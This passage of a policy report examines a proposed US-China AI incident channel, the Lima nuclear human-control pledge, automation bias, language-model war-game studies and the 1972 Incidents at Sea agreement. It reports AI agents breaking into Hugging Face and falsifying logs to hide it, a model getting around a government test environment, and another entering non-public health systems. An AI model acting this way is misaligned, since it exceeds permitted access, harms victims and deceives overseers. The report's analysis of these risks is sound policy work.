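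In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up a Defense Telephone Link. Calls require 48 hours' notice, which makes the link nearly useless while an accident is unfolding. It went unused in August 2022, when US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. China cancelled several other military dialogues in protest, and although it never formally suspended the link, Elmgren and Koh judge that the cancellations made it effectively unusable. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

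In all these cases the message failed at the receiving end, but perhaps for different reasons. In 2001 the Chinese officials whom the Americans tried to reach may have lacked the authority to say anything until the leadership settled its position. In 2023 the refusal was deliberate. Better staffing might solve the first problem, but the second is a matter of policy.

China follows this policy because its officials suspect that a dependable crisis line would make American patrols safer and therefore easier to continue. American ships and aircraft patrol close to China's coast, while Chinese forces seldom come near the American mainland. American diplomats summarise the Chinese argument as a refusal to give speeders seat belts. Li Shangfu, then China's defence minister, told a security conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the way to prevent incidents was for foreign ships and aircraft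 to stay away.

Austin had told the same conference a day earlier that dialogue was a necessity, not a reward. American officials also say that the patrols are lawful and will go on whether or not Beijing answers their calls. The patrols did continue in 2022 and 2023 while military contacts were frozen, so closing the line did not keep American forces away, and it made an accident more dangerous.

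Beijing's objection applies less well to AI. Both countries run advanced AI systems that could escape control and do damage abroad, so either might need to send or receive a warning. Elmgren and Koh consider this rough symmetry the best protection against the familiar Chinese tactic of asking for concessions in return for joining a channel. They see signs that both governments now take the danger seriously. Mythos prompted an American executive order on oversight of frontier models, and China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

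The symmetry is incomplete because the best-known incidents of 2026 involved American models, so Washington would have had to make the embarrassing calls. But Chinese systems have shown similar behaviour. According to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, researchers reported that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

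The military links may also improve. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed at the September summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Even if they sign it, a separate line for AI incidents may be useful, because a dispute over Taiwan would probably disrupt military contacts first.

### What is public about the channel

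Bessent has described the channel's purpose only in general terms. In September he spoke of incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By November he was describing a way for each side to quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving the sender's own models, EconoTimes reported. Neither description sets a threshold for using the channel. Stephen Wu, an investor whom The Straits Times quotes, asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

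The Moscow hotline had no defined threshold either, but its users were heads of government. Staff at a notification office need a rule, because a junior official who must decide alone whether an event is serious enough to report to a rival power will usually refer the question to a superior and wait.

Bessent's phrase about the sender's own models is hard to apply to many Chinese models, because their developers publish the parameters and anyone can download, alter and run them. If a criminal in a third country used Kimi K3 to attack an American bank, the Chinese government might reasonably say that it had nothing to report, and Moonshot would have no record of what the criminal did. American companies mostly run their leading models on computers they control, so they can search their own records.

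The staffing also remains undisclosed, and no public text obliges either side to answer messages or investigate incidents. The Trump administration may be reluctant to accept much obligation. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He might see a promise to investigate at China's request as a step towards global governance, though a promise to reply to messages would hardly amount to that.

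By early December the AI channel had existed on paper for about ten weeks, as long as it took to get the Moscow link running in 1963. The two governments may have opened it without saying so. But ministry officials and company staff need to know in advance whom to tell, so a channel that may not exist is of little use to them.

The more serious gap is inside each country. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Some states have passed such laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. In September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to find and fix safety problems. The accord doesn't require them to notify regulators and sets no deadlines. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force,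 is working on reporting procedures but has no regulatory power to impose them. The government's main AI testing centre, in the Commerce Department, has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has nearly $90 million.

The Chinese government has more power over its companies, but it divides the work among several agencies. Lee and Hedlin list the Cyberspace Administration of China (the lead AI regulator), the industry ministry, the science ministry and the state planning commission. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a Slovenian version of their article, adds that some of these agencies lack technical staff. Many of China's best experts work at research institutes that cannot make a company open its most advanced models or internal logs.

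The China AI Safety and Development Association represents China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. Its well-connected experts, including a former vice foreign minister, could help explain a warning to the leadership, but they would need another agency to investigate it. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association did not appear set up to test frontier models itself.

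### Proposed designs

Specialists have proposed different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on events with grave physical or economic effects, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close.

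Triolo's trigger would produce earlier warnings, because an agent usually gets into a system before it breaks anything. It would also produce many more warnings, most of them about trivial events. With Chan's trigger, officials on both sides could take every message seriously, but some would arrive after the damage. The two governments could use both triggers by exchanging reports of unauthorised access at a technical level and reserving urgent alerts for harm.

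Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, divides incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks that use AI. She proposes sending messages quickly to both leaders if an incident involves nuclear command and control or infrastructure of similar importance. The response depends on the type of incident, but officials often cannot tell in the first hours which type it is.

Elmgren and Koh would keep the channel voluntary, civilian and limited to technical facts, leaving out disputes about blame. They define an AI incident as a discrete event in which an AI system endangers life or property and an urgent, large-scale response is needed. Clearly hostile acts by a state would be handled through other channels. The State Department could lead on the American side, with help from the Commerce Department's testing centre, which already works with the main AI companies. On the Chinese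 side, they suggest the foreign ministry together with the Cyberspace Administration, so that a notice could reach technical staff without first going up the political chain. They also want regular exchanges outside emergencies to keep staff on both sides in practice.

This design addresses the history of unanswered calls fairly well, because a civilian technician who receives a factual notice every month is more likely to pick up than a defence minister during a dispute. But keeping attribution out of the channel would be difficult, because the victim would first want to know whether the other side had acted on purpose. Governments would accept voluntary reporting more easily than a binding rule, but each could stay silent about its most embarrassing incidents.

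In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that would write shared definitions and notification procedures and review each incident afterwards. The reviews would help each side decide whether to believe the other, because after several of them it would know how often the other's explanations had proved true. Godek and Elmgren would also include people from industry, who hold most of the evidence.

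In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian non-profit, call for Washington and Beijing to make a habit of talking. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflict. Such a system would be valuable if an AI incident had damaged ordinary networks.

Triolo doubts that much of this can work until each government requires its own major AI companies to report serious incidents. Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is weak, but they would start on the channel anyway because building it will take time. The two positions are compatible, since officials can set up the channel while legislators debate reporting requirements. But Triolo is right that a company's warning has to reach its own government before that government can pass it on, and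 an incident from July 2026 shows how much this matters.

### If the target had been a Chinese hospital

From 11 to 13 July 2026, nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. The agents were taking part in a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report that VOA relayed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source on 20 July.

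A foreign victim is entirely plausible. In June an OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, though the company said it had no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Suppose, then, that the July agents had disabled the computers of a large hospital in Shanghai, and that the incident channel was already running. If OpenAI had needed the same time to recognise its own agents, knowledge of the event would have spread roughly like this:

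| Date | In China | At OpenAI | In the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Hospital staff see their systems fail and call in investigators | Nobody has connected the agents to the hospital | Nobody has reason to look |
| 14–19 July | Investigators may find signs of an American origin | Still no connection | Officials may face an accusation that they cannot answer |
| 20 July | Beijing has had a week to form its own view | The company identifies its agents as the likely source | Officials learn of this only if OpenAI tells them |
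| After 20 July | Beijing receives an explanation, if Washington sends one | The company holds the best evidence | Officials decide whether "likely" is enough to act on |

The hospital would have detected the intrusion quickly, because doctors notice when they cannot open patient records. If the agents had only copied data, the hospital might have noticed nothing. Hugging Face also had specialists who could study the intrusion, while a hospital would have had to wait for outside help. According to The Standard, the specialists used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, for part of the analysis because the more restricted American models were less useful for this.

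Attribution takes the longest. For a week after the intrusion ended, the American government could truthfully have told Beijing that it knew nothing about the intrusion. Chinese officials would have had their own suspicions. In September, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. An official who already thought so in July might have guessed correctly that the agents were American but wrongly assumed that someone in Washington had sent them. The falsified logs would have strengthened that suspicion by making the intrusion look deliberate.

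On 20 July, OpenAI, a private company, would have been the first to decide whether to disclose the incident. With no federal duty to report, it could have taken days to confirm its findings and consult its lawyers before calling anyone in government. Washington would then have had to choose between telling Beijing immediately and checking further. If its message turned out to be wrong, it would have confessed to something no American had done, but each further day of checking would have made its eventual explanation look more like a cover story.

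Sending the message would have taken seconds, but neither government has named an office to receive it. If it went to He Lifeng, as the existing arrangement within the trade talks suggests, his staff would have had to find the right people at the Cyberspace Administration, the security ministry and the hospital. Given his rank, they might have managed it within a day, but only if he treated the matter as urgent.

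Beijing would then have had to judge a claim that an American company's agents had accidentally crippled a hospital during a safety exercise. Johnson's message in 1967 was easy to check, since Soviet ships could see the aircraft. In this scenario, most of the proof would have been in OpenAI's records, some of which the agents might have altered. The company would have hesitated to show the others to a foreign government because they could reveal how its systems work. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well it protects sensitive information. According to EconoTimes, Chan suggests starting with technical details that reveal little. OpenAI could have described the intrusion closely enough for investigators in Shanghai to compare it with the hospital's own records. A match would have shown that the agents belonged to OpenAI but left open whether someone had ordered the attack.

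In the best case, OpenAI would have confirmed that the agents had stopped and would have helped the hospital recover, and Beijing would have protested but taken no further action. But the explanation could not have arrived before 20 July, and Chinese leaders might have retaliated by then.

A question from Beijing might have saved several days of that time, whereas a faster link would have saved almost none. If Chinese officials had asked on 13 July whether an American AI system could be responsible, the Commerce Department's testing centre could have asked the few companies able to run hundreds of such agents at once. OpenAI might still have needed time to find the answer, but it would have started looking a week earlier. The channel Bessent has described carries notices from the country whose models caused the incident. It should also carry questions from the victim, with an agreed deadline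 for a first reply, even if Washington can only say that it is still checking.

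## Keeping humans in control of nuclear and military decisions

A warning over the incident channel can prevent retaliation only if a person still decides whether to retaliate. Human-control pledges are meant to keep that decision with a person. The United States and China publicly made such a pledge about nuclear weapons in 2024. In November 2026, Bessent described another about major military operations, but neither government has published it.

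### The Lima pledge

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government issued its own account of the meeting, but the same wording appears in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and in the English version of the Chinese account, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), on the website of China's Ministry of Commerce. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, singled out the pledge as the one notable development in an American text that largely repeated the previous year's.

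The sentence does not mention AI, but the passage around it does, and Xinhua's short bulletin *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) makes the link explicit by adding "instead of AI". The Chinese-language report by Han and Yang is worded slightly more loosely, and could be read to mean that the two countries will stand by a decision to have humans control nuclear use. Under either wording, letting a machine launch nuclear weapons on its own would break the pledge.

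According to the American readout, the leaders also stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese accounts leave that out, so the sentence on nuclear weapons is the only military commitment on AI that both governments published.

China reportedly resisted committing to human control of nuclear weapons for months before Lima, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). In September 2024, governments at a summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a non-binding text that included such control, but China did not join them, as GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), a reporter asked Sullivan what had changed, and he declined to explain Chinese thinking. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside,"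 he said. "We had this agreement today."

The difference in wording may explain part of the change. The Seoul text followed wording from a joint paper that the United States, Britain and France wrote for the 2022 review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In it, the three countries promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself, so a government that accepts it makes no promise about the computers that detect an attack or draft a response.

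American policy was already broader than the pledge. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review promised to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions, and a White House framework of October 2024 told national-security agencies not to use AI to remove that human. In December 2024, a month after Lima, Congress wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. That provision is a statement of policy, so it guides the Pentagon but sets no penalties. Britain's 2022 defence AI strategy also promised human political control of its nuclear weapons.

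The Los Angeles Times later described the Lima agreement as a promise to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is far broader than what the presidents agreed to.

### The chain of nuclear command

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take half that. A government that wants to respond before the missiles land has to complete every step below in that time.

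| Link | What happens | What AI could do there | Does the Lima pledge cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites see the heat of a launch, and radars later track the missiles | Pick out launches from background heat and clutter | No |
| Warning assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean a real attack | Estimate how likely an attack is | No |
| Advice to the leader | Commanders present options and the time left | Draft options, predict the enemy's reply, calculate the deadline | No |
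| Decision | The leader orders a strike or waits | Nothing, if the pledge holds | Yes |
| Transmission | Staff authenticate the order and send it to the forces | Route messages around damaged links | Only indirectly |
| Launch | Crews check the order and fire | Plan flight paths, assign new targets | Only indirectly |

The pledge indirectly covers transmission and launch, because a machine that forged an order or fired without one would be using nuclear weapons without a human decision. The pledge does not prohibit using a machine to deliver a genuine order faster.

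Both militaries have reasons to want AI in the early stages of nuclear decision-making. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in October 2024 that AI would help commanders handle more data in less time, but that it must never make the decision for them. China has for decades kept many of its warheads apart from their missiles, so its leaders had little need to decide within minutes. According to the Pentagon, China is now building the satellites, radars and procedures to launch on warning of an attack. Chinese officers would then face the same time pressure as American officers, and the same temptation to let software sort the warning data.

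AI in these links could also make war less likely. In November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at the North American air defence command, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Good software might have spotted the mismatch sooner. Banning AI from the whole chain would forgo such benefits, which is a serious argument for narrower wording.

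### A human decision built from machine inputs

Suppose a country installs an AI warning tool that detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. The tool sounds an alarm. The chance that the attack is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was that day before the alarm, which can be called *p*:

chance that the attack is real = 0.99*p* ÷ (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*))

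On an ordinary day, when *p* might be one in a million, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being true. In a grave crisis, when *p* might be one in a thousand, the same alarm from the same tool has about a 91% chance of being true. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that the decision depends heavily on judging what the other side intends, and intelligence staff may use AI for that as well.

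Next, another program drafts three options, each a strike of a different size. It leaves out the option of waiting because its designers asked for responses. A third program calculates that the country's own missile silos will be hit in six minutes. The leader reads the screen and chooses the smallest strike.

The country kept the Lima pledge because a human made the decision. But the leader's belief that an attack was under way, the list of possible responses and the deadline all came from software. In the six minutes available, the leader could have rejected all of it, but only by trusting a hunch over every instrument in the room.

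The United States guards against false alarms by requiring two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and ground radars, to show the same attack. The rule works because the two seldom fail at the same time. If one AI model interprets the data from both, an error in that model can make them appear to agree. Keeping the two data streams separate until an officer compares them would preserve the check, but the Lima text does not require it.

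### How people treat machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook problems the machine does not flag. The best recent experiment on it comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course in using AI diagnosed six cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the doctors who received sound advice.

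In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study closer to a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with no experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Training should therefore help, but a short course could leave officers with just enough knowledge to rely on the algorithm too much.

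An older laboratory study, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), found larger effects. Students monitored a simulated cockpit, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The instruments showed everything they needed, and the researchers had told students with the aid that it could be wrong.

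Unlike doctors, survey respondents and students, missile-warning officers drill constantly and work in teams. One such officer, Stanislav Petrov, famously judged a warning false in September 1983, when Soviet satellites reported five American missiles in flight. He knew that the system was new and thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The warning would have been harder to dismiss if the system had also produced a fluent explanation of why the enemy might fire exactly five.

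Wartime pressure may do more damage than poor training. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military hopes to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He argued that commanders could come to depend on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He also said analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

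### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to find out what advice a language model would give in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and picked an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne ran 21 games with 329 turns in all.

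At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model chose to surrender or fully accommodate its opponent, though models sometimes reduced the violence. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply when it faced a known deadline. This matters for the chain of command because the deadline there may be a machine's estimate.

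Advice also differs by model. The benchmark *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on nearly 400 expert-written scenarios. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Many of the models also recommended milder action when advising China or Russia than when advising the United States or Britain. Two governments could therefore unintentionally get different advice about escalation, either because they bought different models or because they asked the same model from opposite sides.

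*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), the earlier study, used weaker models but repeated its simulations more often. Each of five models played all eight countries in a fictional world for two simulated weeks, ten times from each of three starting situations: calm, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some degree, often through arms races and sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training produced the worst results.

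Unlike these studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared models with human players, 214 national security experts who worked in teams through a fictional US–China crisis. The simulated teams made many of the same choices as the human teams, but they could be more aggressive, and changes in the scenario affected them strongly. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their choices, so the models were poor stand-ins for any particular group of people.

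These experiments provide little evidence of how often a real command system would escalate. Payne's 95% figure comes from three models playing under one set of rules, with nuclear strikes always available as an option. Twenty-one games are too few for a precise rate even under those conditions. The models may treat the exercise as fiction, and their training text includes many stories and strategy papers in which crises get worse. Real leaders hear from allies and from advisers who object, and they have a strong personal interest in staying alive. The models tested are also older than those now in use, which may behave better or worse.

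A more basic difference is that the models in these games made the decisions, which is the one thing the Lima pledge forbids. In an actual command post, a model would be more likely to advise an officer, who would then decide. The simulations give a reason to distrust that advice, and the studies of automation bias suggest that officers might follow it anyway. How strongly the two effects combine in trained military staff matters more than either result alone, but it remains unclear.

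### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent's account of the Shenzhen summit goes well beyond nuclear weapons, but he described the understanding in several ways. He told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to a Reuters report on AsiaOne. Later in the interview, he spoke only of human involvement in launching major operations.

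These are different rules. The first would cover a program that chooses a supply route. A general could satisfy the last by giving the order to begin, whatever the machines do afterwards.

The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details or timetable. Trump was promising future rules, while his treasury secretary described one that the leaders had already agreed on. VOA reported that no written statement from the talks contained that understanding.

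The official Chinese account doesn't contain it either. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The text does not mention military use. It attributes the remark to Xi alone, but reports that both sides agreed to a plan for "strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* cites the Chinese readout for an even vaguer pledge of greater cooperation on AI.

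Xi may have agreed in conversation to something his officials preferred not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark about human control into a military commitment. Either way, the understanding is weaker than the Lima pledge, although it covers a wider subject. Both governments published the Lima pledge, so officials in either capital could cite their own government's text. The Shenzhen account gives Chinese officers no instruction about weapons, and American officers have only a television interview with Bessent, the Treasury secretary.

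### What "major" and "involved" would have to mean

Neither government has publicly explained which operations count as major, how much human participation is enough, or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar (*US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved*). The Czech news site Volný asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation at once or would have to confirm each strike.

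A commander might send a swarm of 300 drones against radars and missile batteries on an enemy coast. The batteries move and nobody can list their exact positions beforehand, so the drones must find them.

A "major" operation would be more practical to define by its target than by the number of drones or expected deaths. The definition could cover, for example, any attack on the other country's home territory, nuclear forces or command posts. A commander knows before launch where the drones are going, so it would be clear whether the definition applied. In contrast, a commander could avoid a limit on the number of drones by splitting 300 of them into ten groups of 30, and a limit on expected deaths would depend on a forecast that an AI tool might supply. Defining the term by target would also cover a small attack with large consequences, such as one on a radar that serves both air defence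 and nuclear warning.

"Involved" is harder to define. If a person must confirm every strike, each drone needs a radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and 300 drones may find their targets within minutes of each other, leaving little time to confirm each strike. If approving the launch is enough, the rule changes almost nothing, since commanders already approve launches. As a compromise, a person could set the types of target, the area and the time limit in advance, and the drones would have to stop when the time ran out. Both militaries could accept such a rule and keep their swarms.

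Existing policies restrict autonomous weapons only loosely. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but not human approval of each shot. In United Nations talks, China has proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, whose features include having no human intervention and no means of being stopped. The ban would not cover a swarm that its commander could recall.

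In missile defence, by contrast, requiring close human involvement could lead to deaths. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second comes over a ship's radar horizon some 27 kilometres away, which leaves the crew about 90 seconds. A supersonic missile leaves about half a minute, and an attacker would send several at once. Warships therefore have automatic modes, and the Pentagon directive exempts some supervised local defences against such attacks from its special senior review. The crew's role is to switch the system on, set its limits and switch it off if necessary. Neither the US nor the Chinese navy would accept a rule that required more human involvement than this.

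Any useful definition of "major" has to include some defensive actions as well as attacks. An exemption for defence would work for a ship shooting down a missile, but not for Golden Dome, the American missile shield announced in 2025, which is supposed to include interceptors in space. These would have to hit a long-range missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts three to five minutes. The interceptor needs most of that time for its own flight, so a person would have seconds to approve the shot, and might have none. If the software misclassified a Chinese satellite launch as an attack, an American weapon would destroy a Chinese rocket shortly after liftoff without anyone in Washington having chosen to do so.

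### The value of a cheap promise

Sceptics say that the Lima pledge required neither government to give anything up, because neither meant to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Sullivan largely conceded the premise on the day of the pledge, when he told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leaders had been killed. Even then, it considered a fully automatic version but kept a crew in a bunker instead. The pledge may also reassure people too much, particularly when newspapers describe it as keeping AI out of nuclear command.

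Sullivan replied that "you need to start somewhere, basic principles, and build from there". He warned of a future in which two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything in either field. Automating the nuclear response also has defenders. In 2019 two American specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that shrinking warning times might require an automated system that could direct a response. A government that feared a sudden attack on its leaders might find such a proposal attractive, but officials who opposed it could cite the published pledge. Neither rival can inspect whether the other keeps that promise, though incentives might lead both to keep it.

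The sceptics are right that the pledge required little of either government, but that also made agreement possible six months after the failure in Geneva. This defence is weaker for the period since, because two years on the two governments have not extended the written pledge to warning or advice, where AI is most likely to enter nuclear decisions. Bessent's description is the only record of the broader understanding from Shenzhen. Sullivan himself said he was not predicting further steps and had no assurance that the Trump administration would carry out the agreement.

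Attempts to extend the norm to other states have been no more successful. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications, which called for human control over these systems. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States voted against it and China abstained.

The votes do not show that either government wants to automate a launch. China's abstention fits its earlier refusal in Seoul, since the resolution, like the Seoul text, covered more than the final decision. The American vote is harder to explain, because the United States had promised much the same thing with Britain and France in 2022. Washington may have objected less to the principle than to the UN setting terms for its nuclear forces. Still, both governments wanted to spread their own norm, and they passed up an easy opportunity to do so.

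Russia matters most for any extension, since it and the United States have the world's two largest nuclear arsenals. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met for the first time as a group in Shenzhen, and according to KJZZ they agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. The Lima sentence would be an easy item for those talks, because Putin could adopt it without altering any weapons and the Americans and Chinese would not have to negotiate a new text.

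## Rules of conduct for military encounters

Rules of conduct apply to the crews of ships and aircraft, who often have only seconds to react, while human-control pledges apply to leaders and senior commanders. The model for such rules is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on 25 May 1972. *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003), a study by a Taiwanese naval officer, calls the agreement the most successful confidence-building measure that navies have tried.

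### The 1972 agreement

The Soviet navy grew quickly after the Cuban missile crisis, and by the late 1960s its ships and aircraft were constantly close to American ones. Crews on both sides flew low over each other's decks, bumped hulls, aimed guns and missile launchers, and shone searchlights at each other's bridges. In May 1967, Soviet warships collided with the American destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan as the destroyer tried to keep them away from an aircraft carrier. On 25 May 1968, after several close passes over the carrier Essex, a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea while attempting another, killing its whole crew.

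The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. After two rounds of negotiation, US Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the agreement at the Moscow summit, four years to the day after the bomber crashed.

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) goes through the articles of an incidents at sea agreement. Ships must stay far enough apart to avoid any risk of collision. They may not obstruct the other side's formations, or its ships while they are launching aircraft or taking on supplies. Ships manoeuvring within sight of each other must use agreed international signals. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side must also give notice of actions that could endanger shipping or aircraft,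 normally three to five days ahead, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

The agreement allowed the two navies to keep spying on each other, as long as surveillance ships kept a safe distance and avoided "embarrassing or endangering the ships under surveillance".

No article defines a safe distance. Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the US Navy insisted on general good conduct under the ordinary rules for avoiding collisions. The Soviets gave way after being promised that the two sides could return to the issue, as the historian Richard Moss explains in an essay for the U.S. Naval Institute. Russian officials were still asking for fixed distances in 2017. Without them, two captains can honestly disagree about whether a pass was too close, though with a fixed limit a pilot would know exactly how near he could fly without breaking the rules.

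If a crew broke the rules, the other navy complained through the naval attachés in the two capitals. Naval officers from both countries then reviewed the cases at a private annual meeting, where neither side had anything to gain by making speeches. Because complaints arrived well before the meeting, the accused side had time to investigate. Photographs, charts and logbooks usually showed who was at fault, and Chai reports that the offending side generally admitted it and took corrective action.

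### Evidence that the agreement worked

The figures most often quoted are 100 incidents a year before the agreement and 40 a year after it, but writers date the second figure differently. Chai reports more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 potentially dangerous ones between June 1982 and June 1983. The later count came from John Lehman, then navy secretary, who credited the agreement with the reduction. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 within two years of the signing. Both rely on earlier accounts, one of which may have misdated the number. Chai's version seems safer because it includes a named source and a specific twelve-month period.

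The low count is stronger evidence that the agreement worked if it dates from 1982 rather than 1974. The two governments were on fairly good terms in 1974, so a low count that year could reflect the political mood as much as the agreement. Détente was over by 1982, so friendlier politics cannot explain the count if it was still only 40 then.

The figures also may not be comparable, since "serious" and "potentially dangerous" could be different categories. The later count came from the US Navy, which ran the American side of the agreement. Without knowing how often the fleets met, one cannot tell whether encounters became safer or just less frequent. The late 1960s were also an exceptionally bad period, partly because the Vietnam War brought more ships together, so some decline was likely even without the agreement.

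Warner later wrote that the accord had greatly reduced the number of incidents (Hampton Roads Naval Museum, 2018), but he had negotiated it himself. The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours is better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them. The agreement probably made encounters safer, though the surviving numbers are too rough to show by how much.

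### The Black Sea bumping

In February 1988, two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert the right of innocent passage, which allows foreign ships to cross a country's coastal waters if they do nothing threatening. Soviet warships deliberately bumped them. Both crews were competent, but their governments disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

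*Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) distinguishes technical risks, such as ships manoeuvring too close at high speed, from political ones, where a government uses an encounter to challenge an interpretation of international law. The 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement dealt with technical risks and covered the high seas, not coastal waters. Washington and Moscow needed a separate joint interpretation of the law on innocent passage to settle the legal dispute behind the 1988 Black Sea bumping incident.

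The agreement also had no rules for submarines that meet underwater. The United States insisted on leaving them out, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Neither navy could have complained about a close pass without revealing that it had been tracking the other's submarine.

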